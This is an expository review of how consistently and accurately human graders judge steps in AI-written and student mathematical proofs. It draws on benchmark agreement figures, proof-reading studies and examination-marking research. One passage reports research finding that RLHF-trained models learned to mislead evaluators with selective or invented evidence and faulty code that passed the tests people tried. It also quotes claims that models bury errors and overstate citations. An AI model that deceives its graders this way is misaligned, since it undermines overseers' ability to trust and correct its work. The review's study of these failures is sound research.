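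Graders who disagree about where to set the pass mark can still agree about which proof is better. In *Mathematicians' assessments of the explanatory value of proofs* (Mejía Ramos, Evans and colleagues, 2021), 38 mathematicians compared proofs of the same proposition and showed extremely high agreement about how explanatory they were. Such comparisons don't need a pass mark. However, explanatory value differs from validity, and a well-explained proof can still be wrong.

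### What experts disagree about in AI-written proofs

*IMProofBench* (Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues, 2025) tests AI models on research-level problems. Each problem's author normally grades the models' proofs from 0 (no progress) to 3 (a complete solution). To check how consistently experts grade, the researchers had several people independently grade answers to 18 questions, which gave 144 pairwise comparisons.

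The two graders gave the same score in 81 of 144 comparisons (56.2%). Their scores differed by one point in 48 comparisons and by more in 15, so 89.6% were within one point. Kappa was 0.40, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 27% agreement. Graders also answered eight yes-or-no questions about each proof, and their agreement on these varied widely.

| What graders judged | Agreement |
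|---|---|
| Whether the final result is right | 93.7% |
| Whether the model understood the problem | 81.5% |
| Whether the proof is useful | 75.9% |
| Whether it relies on made-up facts | 74.4% |
| Whether it misunderstands a concept | 74.0% |
| Whether it contains a calculation error | 70.4% |
| Whether it shows insight | 68.9% |
| Whether its logic is flawed | 66.7% |

Experts agreed far more often on whether the result was correct than on whether the logic was, and step labels are meant to capture the logic. If two graders answer "yes" equally often, chance produces at least 50% agreement on a yes-or-no question. The 66.7% agreement on flawed logic would then correspond to a kappa of at most 0.33. The percentages also exclude comparisons in which either grader chose "not sure" or "not applicable", so they omit some of the hardest judgments.

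Schmitt and colleagues attribute the low figures for logic and insight mainly to subjective judgment, but some of the disagreement was error. When they inspected the discrepancies, they found that the second grader sometimes marked a correct solution wrong because the grader didn't know that a result cited by the model existed. The problem's author would be less likely to make this mistake. Agreement on made-up facts was only 74.4%, even though whether a theorem exists doesn't depend on a grader's standards.

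Graders could also find the same error and classify it differently. The grading page has a space where graders can write their own conventions. In the researchers' sample note, matrix errors count as calculation errors and errors of theory count as logic errors. Different conventions may be why agreement on calculation errors was so low, even though a calculation is either right or wrong.

In *GTBench*, Nader, Aljabea and colleagues (2026) had three experienced graders of graduate mathematics judge AI proofs in graph theory, the study of networks. Five models answered each of 11 problems twice, once directly and once after being told to reason step by step. The researchers had excluded ambiguous problems, and the graders had a reference solution. The graders scored each proof 0, 0.5 or 1, then decided for themselves whether it passed. The table gives kappa for the pass-or-fail verdicts.

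| Pair of experts | Direct answers | Step-by-step answers |
|---|---|---|
| First and second | 0.77 | 0.48 |
| First and third | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| Second and third | 0.57 | 0.52 |

Nader and colleagues take the fall from 0.77 to 0.48 as evidence that experts have different standards for partial credit. The procedure allows this, since two experts could both give a proof 0.5 and then record opposite verdicts. But each column covers only 55 proofs. If each expert passed about a quarter of them, as the average scores suggest, the fall means about eleven disagreements instead of five. The first and third experts also agreed more often on those same answers. Some of the disagreement may also come from missed errors. With the step-by-step instruction, one model's proofs averaged 7,611 words, and the experts said they had trouble finding the core argument in that model's answers.

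Gonzalez and colleagues wrote two marking schemes for each problem in QEDBENCH. The expert scheme allows steps that a specialist would find trivial. The course scheme penalizes advanced theorems that the solution doesn't derive, as a lecturer might in an undergraduate course. A proof that correctly cites an advanced theorem without deriving it can therefore deserve full marks under the expert scheme and a lower score under the course scheme.

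The 48 human experts used only the expert scheme, and whether they were stricter or more lenient than AI graders varied by subject. In complex analysis, some AI graders gave scores about 0.15 lower than the experts did. Gonzalez and colleagues think this is because experts accept unstated steps in routine integrals. In combinatorics, one AI grader's scores were 0.36 higher than the experts'. Experts also often took off 0.5 to 0.75 when a proof used an advanced theorem to skip a core derivation, which the researchers interpret as experts enforcing teaching standards without being told to. But one of their examples is a proof that wrongly assumes a graph is finite, which is an error under either scheme.

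### One label or a spread of labels

Developers can respond to such disagreement by writing stricter guidelines and settling on one label for each step. The best argument for this is that a PRM should learn a standard that somebody chose. If half the graders accept unexplained facts and half don't, the model will learn a mixture that depends on who graded which solution. A clear rule also makes mistakes visible, because a grader who departs from it is wrong, and the project can retrain or remove that person.

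Requiring graders to agree on a single label also protects a correct minority. Suppose three graders miss a division by zero and a fourth finds it. Recording that 75% of graders accepted the step gives the three mistakes more weight than the correct judgment. If the graders had to agree, the fourth could show the others the error.

Developers can instead keep every grader's label. A PRM already outputs a probability, so they could train it toward 0.75 when three out of four graders accept a step. This preserves information when the graders understand the step equally well and differ only over the standard it should meet. A developer who wants proofs that nearly every reader will accept needs to know that a quarter of experts would object, and a majority label would hide this.

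Forced choices can also make small differences look large. For *WirelessMathBench-XL* (2025), experts rated candidate questions on a five-level scale, where a score of 3 or higher meant they would include the question. Pairs of raters reached opposite verdicts 882 times, but in 45.2% of these cases one had given a 2 and the other a 3, so they may have nearly agreed. However, raters chose the same level only 32.5% of the time, with a kappa of 0.10. When agreement is this poor, much of the spread in ratings may be noise, and keeping the spread would also keep the noise.

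*Seeing the Big Picture* suggests that, because some items are ambiguous, a kappa of about 0.45 to 0.50 may be close to the best a model can achieve. The paper's own figures make this doubtful, because a third rater reached consensus in nearly all the disputed cases and at most 20 of the 150 items were open to legitimate disagreement. A model could therefore match the settled labels much more closely than the two teachers first matched each other.

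A spread of labels is much more useful if graders also record their reasons. A figure of 0.75 could mean that one grader found a real error, raised a false alarm, or wanted more explanation. PRMBench avoids one such mixture by scoring validity and redundancy separately, and a third score could cover missing justification. Developers could then apply whichever standard they wanted without collecting new labels. Graders would probably still disagree, since experts often differed even on IMProofBench's narrower questions, but the separate scores would show what they disagreed about.

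### Do tighter guidelines make labels more accurate?

A rule can make graders agree perfectly without making them better at finding errors. Suppose two graders independently accept half of 100 steps that are true but unexplained, so they agree on about 50. If a new guideline requires them to reject every unexplained step, they will agree on all 100. Whether the labels become more accurate depends on their purpose. If they are meant to identify false statements, each grader's false alarms have doubled from 50 to 100, but every label is now right if they are meant to show whether a reader can check the step.

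Competent graders can disagree even when they share a marking scheme and practise together. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) used a separate marking scheme for each problem, and two experts practised on 108 solutions and discussed their differences before the main grading began. Their scores still differed slightly on proofs that earned partial credit, which the researchers attribute to the ambiguity of proofs in ordinary language and the graders' subjective judgment. The experts resolved these differences by discussion, so the final scores would agree even if the more persuasive expert was wrong. The pilot for *The Answer Is Not the Argument* produced a rule for exploratory reasoning, but for 20.7% of solutions, the two review arms in the main review still disagreed about whether there was an error.

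One person can't apply a fixed standard perfectly either. *Developing Consistency Among Undergraduate Graders Scoring Open-Ended Statistics Tasks* (2024) describes an experienced grader who re-marked a set of student answers after seven years using the same marking scheme. The old and new marks agreed at 0.88 on a version of kappa that penalizes large differences more heavily. The researchers suggest this as a rough guide to the most agreement that different graders could reach on those tasks. The figure comes from only one grader, but claims that guidelines will produce much higher agreement on similar work deserve suspicion.

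Gonzalez and colleagues tested a stricter marking scheme on AI graders, and it didn't bring them closer to human experts. The scores of GPT-5.2 Pro, the best AI grader, had a correlation of 0.69 with the experts' scores under the expert scheme and 0.67 under the stricter course scheme. DeepSeek-V3 became harsher. It passed 35.1% of the proofs that the experts had failed, down from 39.6%, but it failed 16.1% of those they had passed, up from 12.3%. Since the experts passed 67.7% of all proofs, its overall accuracy fell from about 79% to 78%.

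That looks like a change in strictness with no gain in accuracy, but the comparison is unfair to the course scheme because the human scores came from the expert scheme. An AI grader that followed the course scheme perfectly would still have given different scores. The experiment is also weak evidence about human graders, who may respond better to instructions. A fair test would give one group of graders loose guidelines and another tight ones for the same solutions, then check both groups' grades against errors established independently.

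## Which errors graders miss and why

Researchers need arguments with known flaws to find out which errors graders miss. The closest evidence comes from studies in which mathematicians judged short proofs, some of them flawed. The mathematicians were far more expert than most paid annotators, so annotators would probably miss the same errors.

### How people check an argument

For *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?* (2008), Weber asked eight mathematics professors to think aloud while judging arguments in number theory, which was not their research field. Four arguments, supposedly by students, tried to prove that if 3 divides n², then 3 divides n. The other four were harder, at the level of an expository journal.

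Seven of the eight professors worked out what type of proof they were reading, mainly from what it assumed, before going through it line by line. One, seeing that a student had begun with the case where n² is odd, immediately looked further down for the even case. Another rejected an argument at its second line because it assumed what it was supposed to prove.

The line-by-line check was less strict than one might expect. Between them the professors read 225 statements that they could have questioned. They accepted 122 at once without comment, rejected 20 and could not decide about six. They hesitated over the other 77 and then accepted them, for these reasons:

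| How the reader settled the doubt | Statements |
|---|---|
| Rebuilt the missing justification in full | 15 |
| Sketched an informal reason | 33 |
| Tried one or more examples | 19 |
| Something else | 10 |

A grader's informal reason for accepting a step could be thin. One professor accepted the claim that if a product of two numbers leaves remainder 3 when divided by 4, then one factor leaves remainder 1 and the other leaves 3. The professor asked how else two numbers could multiply to give 3, but didn't work through the combinations. The claim is true, but the same reasoning might have led the professor to accept a false one that sounded equally plausible.

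Checking a claim with examples carries a similar risk. One professor had to judge whether 3ᵃ + 1 always leaves remainder 2 when divided by 8 if a is even. The professor tried a = 2, got 10 and moved on. That claim is also true, but another argument relied on a false one, that every number that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4 has a prime factor that does too. Someone who tested 5, 13 and 17 would find nothing wrong, but 9 is a counterexample because its only prime factor is 3.

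Weber suggests that mathematicians may accept examples as evidence because they see how to turn the example into a proof, or because they are content with a high degree of confidence. In *How mathematicians obtain conviction*, Weber, Inglis and Mejia-Ramos (2014) say the standard view, that mathematicians become certain only through deduction, is too simplistic. A grader who settles for high confidence will label most steps correctly but occasionally accept a plausible but false one.

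The counts come from only eight people, who spent at most 20 minutes on any proof. They may also have made a quick but sound check before some of the 122 silent acceptances.

### The dispute over skimming

Several professors in Weber's study said that they skim a proof for the big picture before reading the details. Inglis and Alcock tested this in *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs* (2012) by recording eye movements. Twelve mathematicians and 18 first-year undergraduates judged six short proofs, including the four student arguments Weber had used. A reader who skims first should look at the last line early, but on average the mathematicians first looked at it halfway through their reading time and the students about two-thirds of the way through.

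In a 2013 reply, Weber and Mejía-Ramos argued that averages hide differences between readings, and that on one of the proofs half of the mathematicians had finished a first read-through within 30% of their time. Inglis and Alcock answered in *Skimming* that a single glance at the last line doesn't count as a read-through. One mathematician had looked at that line after 0.6% of the reading time and did not look at it again until 51%. By their interpretation of the data, nobody finished a first read-through much before the 30% mark.

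Because those proofs were short, it remained unclear whether mathematicians skim longer texts. To find out, Inglis and Alcock recorded ten mathematicians reading research papers from their own fields for 17 to 65 minutes (*Watching Mathematicians Read Mathematics*, 2018). None of them reached the last third of the paper in the first third of their reading time. Yet in a survey of 118 mathematicians for *Why and how mathematicians read proofs* (2014), 92% agreed that they often skim a published proof first. The ten were reading to understand rather than to check, but this may not matter much, since *Reading proofs for validation and comprehension* (Panse, Alcock and Inglis, 2018) found negligible differences between the two kinds of reading.

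The eye movements seem better evidence than the self-reports, because people often describe their own habits wrongly. The eye movements are still consistent with Weber's observation that readers identify the type of proof first, because the opening lines of a short proof are often enough to identify its type.

Inglis and Alcock's first study also suggests how experts read proofs differently. Mathematicians and students took about the same time, but the mathematicians' eyes moved between lines about 79 times per proof, compared with 53 for the students. Most of the extra movements were back and forth between neighbouring lines, and in one proof examined more closely, there were more of them where the second line depended on an unstated reason. The students spent 55% of their time on formulas, compared with 45% for the mathematicians. A grader who checks each formula on its own is therefore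 likely to miss an error in how one line follows from another.

### Trust in the author

Readers may also accept a step because they trust whoever wrote it. In *The Effect of Authority on the Persuasiveness of Mathematical Arguments* (2009), Inglis and Mejia-Ramos randomly assigned participants to read an argument with or without its author's name. Participants then rated how persuasive they found it on a scale from 0 to 100.

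In Inglis and Mejia-Ramos's first experiment, with 190 research mathematicians, attaching J. E. Littlewood's name to an argument from a picture raised their ratings of it by 17 points. W. T. Gowers's name raised ratings of an informal argument about the digits of π by about 8 points among mathematicians and students together. Two further experiments, with 71 and 214 mathematicians, found both effects again. But names made no significant difference to ratings of formal proofs, whether the proof was attributed to a textbook or to the well-known mathematician George Pólya. Inglis and Mejia-Ramos conclude that a name matters only if the reader is still unsure after reading the argument.

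The experiments measured how persuasive mathematicians found arguments rather than whether they judged them valid, and the researchers planted no errors. The results therefore don't show that a famous name makes mathematicians overlook mistakes, but they suggest this could happen on steps a reader can't fully check. Mathematicians seem aware that they rely on others' judgment. In an earlier interview study, also called *Why and how mathematicians read proofs* (2011), Weber and Mejía-Ramos list relying on other mathematicians who have read a proof as one of three strategies for judging it.

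Six of the eight professors in the 2008 study said they would check a student's proof differently from a colleague's. In an unfamiliar field, one said he would check every step because he could not trust his intuition, while another said he would probably just believe a step he did not understand if it was in print. Graders of AI solutions face the same choice when a model uses mathematics they don't know.

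### Which kinds of error stand out

For some kinds of error, we have counts of how many mathematicians accepted a flawed argument. The evidence for the rest is only the impressions of people who have graded proofs, so the lower half of this ranking is much less certain than the upper half.

| Kind of error | How readily experts object | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Circularity | Almost always | Counts |
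| False claim about "every" case, a quantifier mistake | Almost always in a short proof | Counts |
| Unstated assumption | About half the time | Counts from one disputed proof |
| Omitted justification | A little more than half the time | Counts, though experts dispute whether it is an error |
| Missing case | Readily if the argument announces its cases | One observed reading |
| Arithmetic slip | Poorly in a long calculation | Impressions |
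| False citation | Only after looking it up | Impressions and one small audit |
| Theorem used outside its conditions | Poorly | Impressions and one small audit |

**Circularity and quantifiers.** One student argument tries to prove that n is a multiple of 3 but begins by assuming n = 3m. All 12 mathematicians in Inglis and Alcock's study rejected it, while 11 of the 18 students accepted it. All 12 mathematicians also rejected the proof with the false claim about prime factors, but eight students accepted that proof. None of Weber's professors accepted either argument, though some may not have reached a verdict.

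These are small samples. Even if mathematicians missed such an error 22% of the time, all 12 members of a group would catch it in about 1 in 20 groups. The proofs were also short, at most about nine lines. A subtler quantifier mistake is to swap "every number has a larger one" for "some number is larger than all the others". In a proof, this can happen when someone chooses a bound for one value of x and later uses it for every x. The six proofs contained no clear example of this mistake, so the counts don't show how often readers catch it.

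**Arithmetic slips.** A third flawed proof rewrites 9n² + 6n + 1 as 3n(n + 2) + 1, but 3n(n + 2) + 1 equals 3n² + 6n + 1. All 12 mathematicians rejected the proof, and half of the students accepted it. But the proof later claims that this expression is divisible by 3, when it is one more than a multiple of 3. The mathematicians could have rejected the proof for that reason without noticing the slip.

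Checkers also make slips. One of Weber's professors, testing whether every number is a power of 2 times an odd number, said that 6 is "2 cubed times 3" and carried on. Long calculations give checkers more chances to slip. According to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, AI models will make a crucial mistake deep inside a tedious calculation, where readers easily miss it. This is an impression, and readers may miss such mistakes more because of the calculation's length than because of the arithmetic.

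Missing cases are harder to notice when nothing in the argument points to them. The professor looked for the even case because the argument explicitly included an odd one. When someone divides by x − 2, the case x = 2 disappears without any such cue, so a reader has to check at every division whether the divisor could be zero.

**Unstated assumptions.** One of the six proofs derives the integral of 1/x by letting k approach −1 in the usual formula for the integral of xᵏ. It exchanges a limit and an integral without explaining why this is allowed. Six mathematicians judged the proof valid and six invalid. One participant thought it was probably valid but had "a lot of assumptions sort of hidden under the hood". Another complained that it was unclear how the proof defined the exponential and the logarithm. The six who accepted the proof may have missed these assumptions or thought them harmless,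 but their verdicts don't show which.

A theorem used outside its conditions may be the hardest kind of error to catch, because the theorem itself is true and the grader may recognize its name. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (Banerjee and Bhattacharjee, 2026) examines eight proofs that Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote for three questions from First Proof. All eight failed, and each contained at least one essential claim with no justification. In some, the model presented the claim as common knowledge, for example by calling a false statement about two probability measures "a fundamental result". In others, it applied a real theorem or formula in a setting where it doesn't hold.

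Banerjee and Bhattacharjee also built a program that searched for phrases such as "well-known" and "standard argument" and asked a second model whether the claim needed support. It found an unjustified claim in only four of the eight proofs. In the other four, no such phrase signaled the problem. The sample is tiny and the test used software rather than human graders, but people face the same difficulty. To catch the error, a grader has to know the theorem's conditions and check them against the case at hand, which takes much more work than recognizing the theorem.

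**False citations.** Banerjee and Bhattacharjee found 22 citations in the eight proofs and matched 16 to real papers. They could not confirm that any of the other six were invented. Their matching was lenient and accepted one reference that gave a real author the wrong initials. In First Proof's own tests, other models had cited nonexistent lemmas and, apparently, a nonexistent paper. Anyone can expose an invented lemma by looking it up. Scientific American also describes a model citing a real result but presenting it as stronger than it is. This takes longer to catch because the grader has to read the cited paper and compare the two statements.

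**Omissions.** One student argument goes straight from "n × n is a multiple of 3" to "n is a multiple of 3". The inference works because 3 is prime, but the argument never mentions this. All eight of Weber's professors noticed the gap. Five rejected the argument, two accepted it, and one could not decide without knowing what the student's class had already proved. In Inglis and Alcock's study, seven of the 12 mathematicians rejected it. At least among Weber's professors, then, the disagreement was about how much a student must explain.

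Larger omissions can be harder to see. In one First Proof answer, a model correctly smoothed a surface near each of its corners but never checked that the smoothed pieces fitted together. Mohammed Abouzaid, who had posed the question, warned that the proof looks complete. In another answer, a model replaced the mathematical objects in the question with simpler ones and solved a problem that was already known. Step labels work badly for such failures because, if every written step is true, a grader who notices that something is missing has no wrong step to mark.

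### Why graders stop looking

A right answer can make a grader less suspicious of the reasoning behind it. In *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning* (1983), Evans, Barston and Pollard asked students whether short arguments were logically valid. An argument can be invalid and still have a true conclusion, as in "All flowers need water; roses need water; so roses are flowers." The students accepted 71% of invalid arguments with believable conclusions but only 10% of those with unbelievable ones.

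Mathematicians are probably less likely to accept a flawed proof because its conclusion is true. None of the mathematicians in Inglis and Alcock's study accepted the three clearly flawed proofs, even though all the theorems were true. But without false theorems for comparison, the study could not measure whether a true conclusion made anyone more lenient. One professor in Weber's study said he doesn't read the proofs in papers if he is already convinced of the result. A grader with the answer key is in much the same position when a solution reaches the right answer, yet many such solutions to hard problems contain a wrong step.

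People also miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people look for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rays of luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one. When only 1% did, they gave up sooner and missed 30%.

If this carries over to step grading, miss rates measured on test sets with many errors will understate how often graders miss errors in everyday work. Half of Inglis and Alcock's proofs had a clear mistake, and half of the solutions in ProcessBench have wrong answers, but wrong steps are rare in solutions to school word problems that reach the right answer. Graders would then miss a larger share of errors as models make fewer of them, even if the graders stayed the same. Lightman and colleagues may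 have reduced the problem for PRM800K by choosing solutions with wrong answers. The effect could also be weaker in grading than in image searches, because a grader usually reads every line, while someone scanning an image can stop at any moment.

The third pressure comes from the models, which developers often train to produce answers that people approve of, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues gave people three to ten minutes to judge models' answers to questions about long texts and to programming problems. The training did not make the models better at the tasks, but it made people more likely to accept wrong answers, by 24 percentage points for the texts and 18 for the programs. The models had learned to defend wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, and to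 write faulty programs that passed the tests people tried.

Those models are old, but mathematicians describe something similar in recent ones. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto told Scientific American that students at least aren't trying to make errors, whereas "the models are not very honest". The magazine's examples of overstated citations and buried mistakes resemble what Wen and colleagues found, but they don't show that training on approval is the cause. A model that had only learned to imitate polished proofs would also make its wrong ones look polished.

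### When graders reject correct steps

In Inglis and Alcock's study, the mathematicians made more false alarms than misses, if every rejection of a sound proof counts as a false alarm. None of the 12 accepted any of the three clearly flawed proofs, but five rejected a proof by contradiction that earlier researchers had classed as valid. One of the five said it had most of the right ingredients in the wrong order. Seven of Weber's eight professors accepted the same proof, and the eighth rejected it because its first three lines were awkward. A developer who wants to know whether the mathematics is right would call these rejections false alarms, though the mathematicians may have meant that the proof was badly written.

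When a method is unfamiliar, graders can be unable to decide whether a step is right, as well as reject it. Four of Weber's professors could not decide whether one line of a correct published proof was justified, although one of them thought the proof was probably valid. Step labels leave little room for such doubt, and PRM800K's rule for steps that aren't easy to verify turns it into a negative label. A grader may also be confident and wrong, like the one in IMProofBench who did not know that a theorem the model cited existed.

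How a grader judges a terse step depends heavily on whether they give the writer the benefit of the doubt. In *The role of authorial context in mathematicians' evaluations of proof*, mathematicians judged proofs more strictly when the supposed author was a student rather than a colleague, although the proofs were correct and lacked only small justifications and definitions. One admitted reading a supposed colleague's proof on the assumption that it would be "correct and good". Some also expected less detail in an exam than in homework. The mathematicians always read the proofs as a colleague's work first and a student's second, so some of the extra criticism may have come from rereading.

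How much graders trust the writer can affect which mistakes they make. Four of the professors in Weber's study said they were quicker to assume a dubious statement was wrong if a student had written it. One explained that he would never finish grading if he gave every student the benefit of the doubt he gave colleagues. Assuming the student is wrong saves time when most odd-looking lines are wrong, but it also rejects some correct lines that only look odd. Trusting the writer avoids those false alarms but lets more errors through.

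A reference solution can also cause false alarms, because a correct solution that uses another method may not match any of its lines. Suppose the reference solves x² + 6x + 5 = 0 by factoring, and the model writes (x + 3)² = 4. A hurried grader looking for (x + 1)(x + 5) may mark the step wrong, although both methods give −1 and −5. Lightman and colleagues withheld reference solutions to avoid this bias, and Uesato and colleagues had the impression that some of their graders relied too closely on the reference solutions.

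## General annotators and subject experts compared

Some reasoning follows such strict rules that people without expertise can grade it very consistently. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) describes BIG-Bench Mistake, a dataset of solutions to five kinds of puzzle by PaLM 2, a Google language model. For four of the five, annotators with no domain expertise followed written guidelines to mark the first wrong step in each solution. They graded 300 solutions to each kind of puzzle. At least three people graded each solution, and the majority label became the final one.

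| Puzzle | Average steps | Solutions with a wrong answer | Solutions with a marked mistake | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 11.7 | 255 | 266 | 0.979 |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 5.4 | 255 | 260 | 0.998 |
| Logical deduction | 8.3 | 255 | 294 | 0.996 |
| Multistep arithmetic | 5.0 | 255 | 238 | 0.984 |

Generalists can do this well because the guidelines can state every relevant rule, and the puzzle and solution contain everything else a grader needs. In one solution, the model sorts four words and then leaves "hypochlorite" out of the result, a mistake anyone can see by comparing the result with the list. Graders don't have to judge whether a theorem applies or whether the solution explains enough. In the fifth puzzle, which is about closing brackets in the right order, the solutions varied so little that a program did most of the grading. Tyen and colleagues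 picked puzzles whose mistakes are clear-cut and can be identified without expertise, so the alphas show how well generalists can do in nearly ideal conditions.

Even in these conditions, graders who agree can be wrong. Of the 300 arithmetic solutions, 255 have wrong answers and should contain a mistake, but the annotators marked mistakes in only 238, so at least 17 solutions have a wrong answer and no marked mistake. The automatic answer check may have rejected some correct answers because of their formatting, but most of the annotators could also have missed the same mistakes.

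### Students and competition mathematicians grading proofs

Proofs leave more to a grader's judgment. In *When LLMs Help*, Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro (2026) compared graduate and undergraduate teaching assistants on an undergraduate computer science course that requires proofs. They took the hardest proof question from one assignment, which had five parts, and randomly selected 30 student submissions. One of three graduates and one of three undergraduates independently graded each submission against a marking scheme.

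The two groups agreed on 86.67% of the grades for solution quality and about 95% of those for writing quality. They disagreed on 20 of the 150 solution-quality grades, and 17 of those disagreements were on two of the five parts. Graders often disagreed because one of them had missed an error, but Mahinpei and colleagues don't report which group missed more. They also never had two graduates grade the same submission, and two graduates might have disagreed just as often. The study suggests that undergraduates who know a course well can grade much as graduates do, but it doesn't show whether they find as many errors.

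There is weak evidence that the graduates found more mistakes than the undergraduates. An AI system that graded the same work often identified real mistakes, although it penalized them too heavily. On the part where the two groups disagreed most, its grade matched the graduate's on 20 submissions and the undergraduate's on 14, but a difference of six submissions is too small to rely on.

People with much stronger backgrounds still overlook errors. Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) recruited 13 judges for *The Open Proof Corpus*, a set of 5,062 AI-written proofs. The judges had all competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the last stages of selection for it. Most of the problems came from high-school competitions. The judges marked each proof correct or incorrect and saw an official solution when one was available.

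Two judges graded about 10% of the proofs, and they agreed on 90.4% of these. If the doubly graded proofs were correct as often as the rest (43%), kappa would be about 0.80. Dekoninck and colleagues estimate each judge's error rate by assuming that both judges are wrong with the same probability p and that their mistakes are independent. They then agree when both are right or both are wrong:

(1 − p)² + p² = 0.904

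This gives p ≈ 5%. The real rate could be higher if judges tend to overlook the same errors. Most disagreements came from errors that one judge overlooked, so clearer instructions could not have prevented them.

Judges could abstain if they lacked the expertise for a proof or found it too convoluted. They could also mark a verdict as uncertain, which they did for less than 3% of the proofs. If the 5% estimate is right, at least two in five wrong verdicts came from judges who expressed no doubt. Abstentions removed some of the hardest proofs, so the judges would probably have made more mistakes if they had been required to grade every proof.

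After judges had graded several hundred proofs, the researchers began showing them summaries by OpenAI's o4-mini that pointed out possible gaps but gave no verdict. Judges said the summaries made them faster and better at finding errors. To test whether the summaries biased judges, the researchers compared how often judges agreed with o4-mini's own verdicts before and after the change, and found no significant difference.

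That result is only mildly reassuring, because the researchers kept adjusting the mix of problems, and a change in difficulty could have hidden a shift toward the model's opinions. It also fits poorly with the judges' reports. When o4-mini graded proofs, it matched the human verdicts about 84% of the time, so judges who became more accurate should also have agreed with it more often. Perhaps the improvement was too small to measure. The researchers left the summaries out where o4-mini also chose which proofs the judges would see.

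### Few studies give both groups the same steps

No study seems to have had generalists and subject experts independently label the same steps of AI-written solutions. *LSR-Ben* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It describes a benchmark of scientific and logical reasoning in which people with a bachelor's degree in the relevant subject graded the science solutions, and graduates supplied by an annotation company graded the logic solutions. All three annotators agreed on 76% to 87% of solutions across the four sciences and 72% to 92% across the five types of logic.

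The ranges overlap, but this is weak evidence about expertise because the two groups graded different problems. Annotators could also skip a solution if they didn't know enough, and those who disagreed read each other's reasons and could change their labels. Specialists working in their own profession don't always agree closely either. For *MedPRMBench*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had pairs of hospital physicians label 5,763 steps of medical reasoning into which AI models had inserted errors. The physicians agreed on 84.7% of the steps, with a kappa of 0.69, but the study had no generalists for comparison.

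Inglis and Alcock gave mathematicians and students the same arguments. The students accepted the clearly flawed proofs about half the time, while the mathematicians never did. Neither group had a reference solution or a marking scheme. Experts and novices differ much less when they have a marking scheme, as in research on school examinations.

### Education, subject knowledge and practice

The examination studies are useful because they separate kinds of expertise that usually go together. For *Towards a new model of marking accuracy*, Suto and Nádas (2008) recruited five groups of seven to nine people to mark an international biology examination for pupils of about 16. They all used the official marking scheme, practised on sample answers, and then marked the same 50 answers to each of 23 questions. The researchers counted how often each person gave the same mark as the principal examiner,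 the senior examiner in charge.

| Group | Agreement with the principal examiner |
|---|---|
| Experienced examiners | 94% |
| Biology teachers who had never marked the examination | 92% |
| Biology graduates with no teaching or marking experience | 89% |
| Graduates in other subjects with no such experience | 88% |
| People without a degree or such experience | 87% |

On 13 of the questions, markers only had to match or look for simple items, and every group was nearly perfect. The groups differed on the other ten, where markers had to judge what the candidate had written. If the groups did equally well on the simple questions, the overall seven-point gap between the first and last groups corresponds to about 16 points on the harder ones. Grading a step of a proof is more like marking the harder questions.

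Suto and Nádas conclude that education matters more than experience. In their statistical models, the best predictor of accuracy was a marker's highest qualification in any subject, followed by qualifications in a relevant subject, teaching experience and marking experience. They suggest that the main skill is interpreting a marking scheme as its author intended, and that most graduates can do this.

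The table seems to show the opposite, since inexperienced biology graduates were only two points above people without a degree but five points below the examiners. The researchers' explanation is that markers with more experience also tended to have more education. That may be right, but there were too few markers to separate the two effects convincingly. Accuracy was also measured against the principal examiner's marks, so some of the examiners' lead may only show that they shared that person's habits.

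Teaching and marking experience made little difference to accuracy in an earlier study of mathematics and physics examinations, described in *The 'Marking Expertise' projects* (Suto and Nádas, 2007). All the markers had a relevant degree, but only one group had taught and marked before. The groups' accuracy differed significantly on one of 20 mathematics questions and two of 13 physics questions, but one or two such differences would be expected by chance. Both groups had attended meetings to go over their marks with the principal examiner, which helped the newcomers much more than the experienced markers, particularly on complex questions. Newcomers who already know the subject may therefore learn most of what they lack from brief training.

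Experience may improve consistency more than accuracy. *The effect of marker background and training on the quality of marking* (Meadows and Billington, 2010) compared 97 English examiners with trainee teachers and undergraduates, and found the groups equally accurate overall. The examiners were more consistent than the undergraduates, but some undergraduates marked as well as the best examiners. A project can find such people by testing candidates on real grading, but will overlook them if it hires by credentials.

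Knowing the exact field hardly mattered in these school examinations, where graduates in other subjects were just one point behind biology graduates. Pointer's *A Rasch analysis of the quality of marking of GCSE Science* found at most minor differences when specialists in one science marked another in English science papers for the same age group. The clarity of the marking scheme and the markers' training probably mattered more.

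At research level, field knowledge matters much more, because no marking scheme can list every result a solution might correctly use. Some IMProofBench graders rejected correct proofs because they didn't know a cited theorem. Schmitt and colleagues also quote an expert who didn't know a model's correct approach, even though it was "relatively fundamental". Field knowledge also helps graders find errors. The models often made only one false claim in a proof, and some presented it as a well-known result. A specialist may know that such a claim is false even when a good mathematician from another field would have no reason to doubt it.

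These results suggest that expertise matters more when graders have to supply more knowledge from memory. Grading a sorting puzzle requires almost no such knowledge, and the marking scheme for a school examination provides most of what a grader needs. Graders of undergraduate proofs need general mathematical training, and graders of research proofs often need training in the exact field as well.

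### Selection, pay and time

Comparisons between datasets can't show how much expertise improves grading, because expert and generalist graders usually differ in other ways too. Uesato and colleagues rejected most of their candidate graders, so their labels show how well an unusually careful minority can grade. Dekoninck and colleagues contacted each of their judges personally to make sure they were qualified and motivated. Either group might grade better than a typical member of the other, regardless of their degrees.

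The time annotators have also varies widely. The 13 judges of the Open Proof Corpus finished in four weeks, averaging about 15 proofs each per day. In Mishra, Pathiraja and colleagues (2025), *Investigating the Shortcomings of LLMs in Step-by-Step Legal Reasoning*, evaluators spent 30 to 60 minutes on each chain of legal reasoning, with only four or five steps per chain on average. They were also instructed to check their labels against an expert's answer. A layperson who spends ten minutes on a step with the answer at hand may well find errors that a hurried specialist misses.

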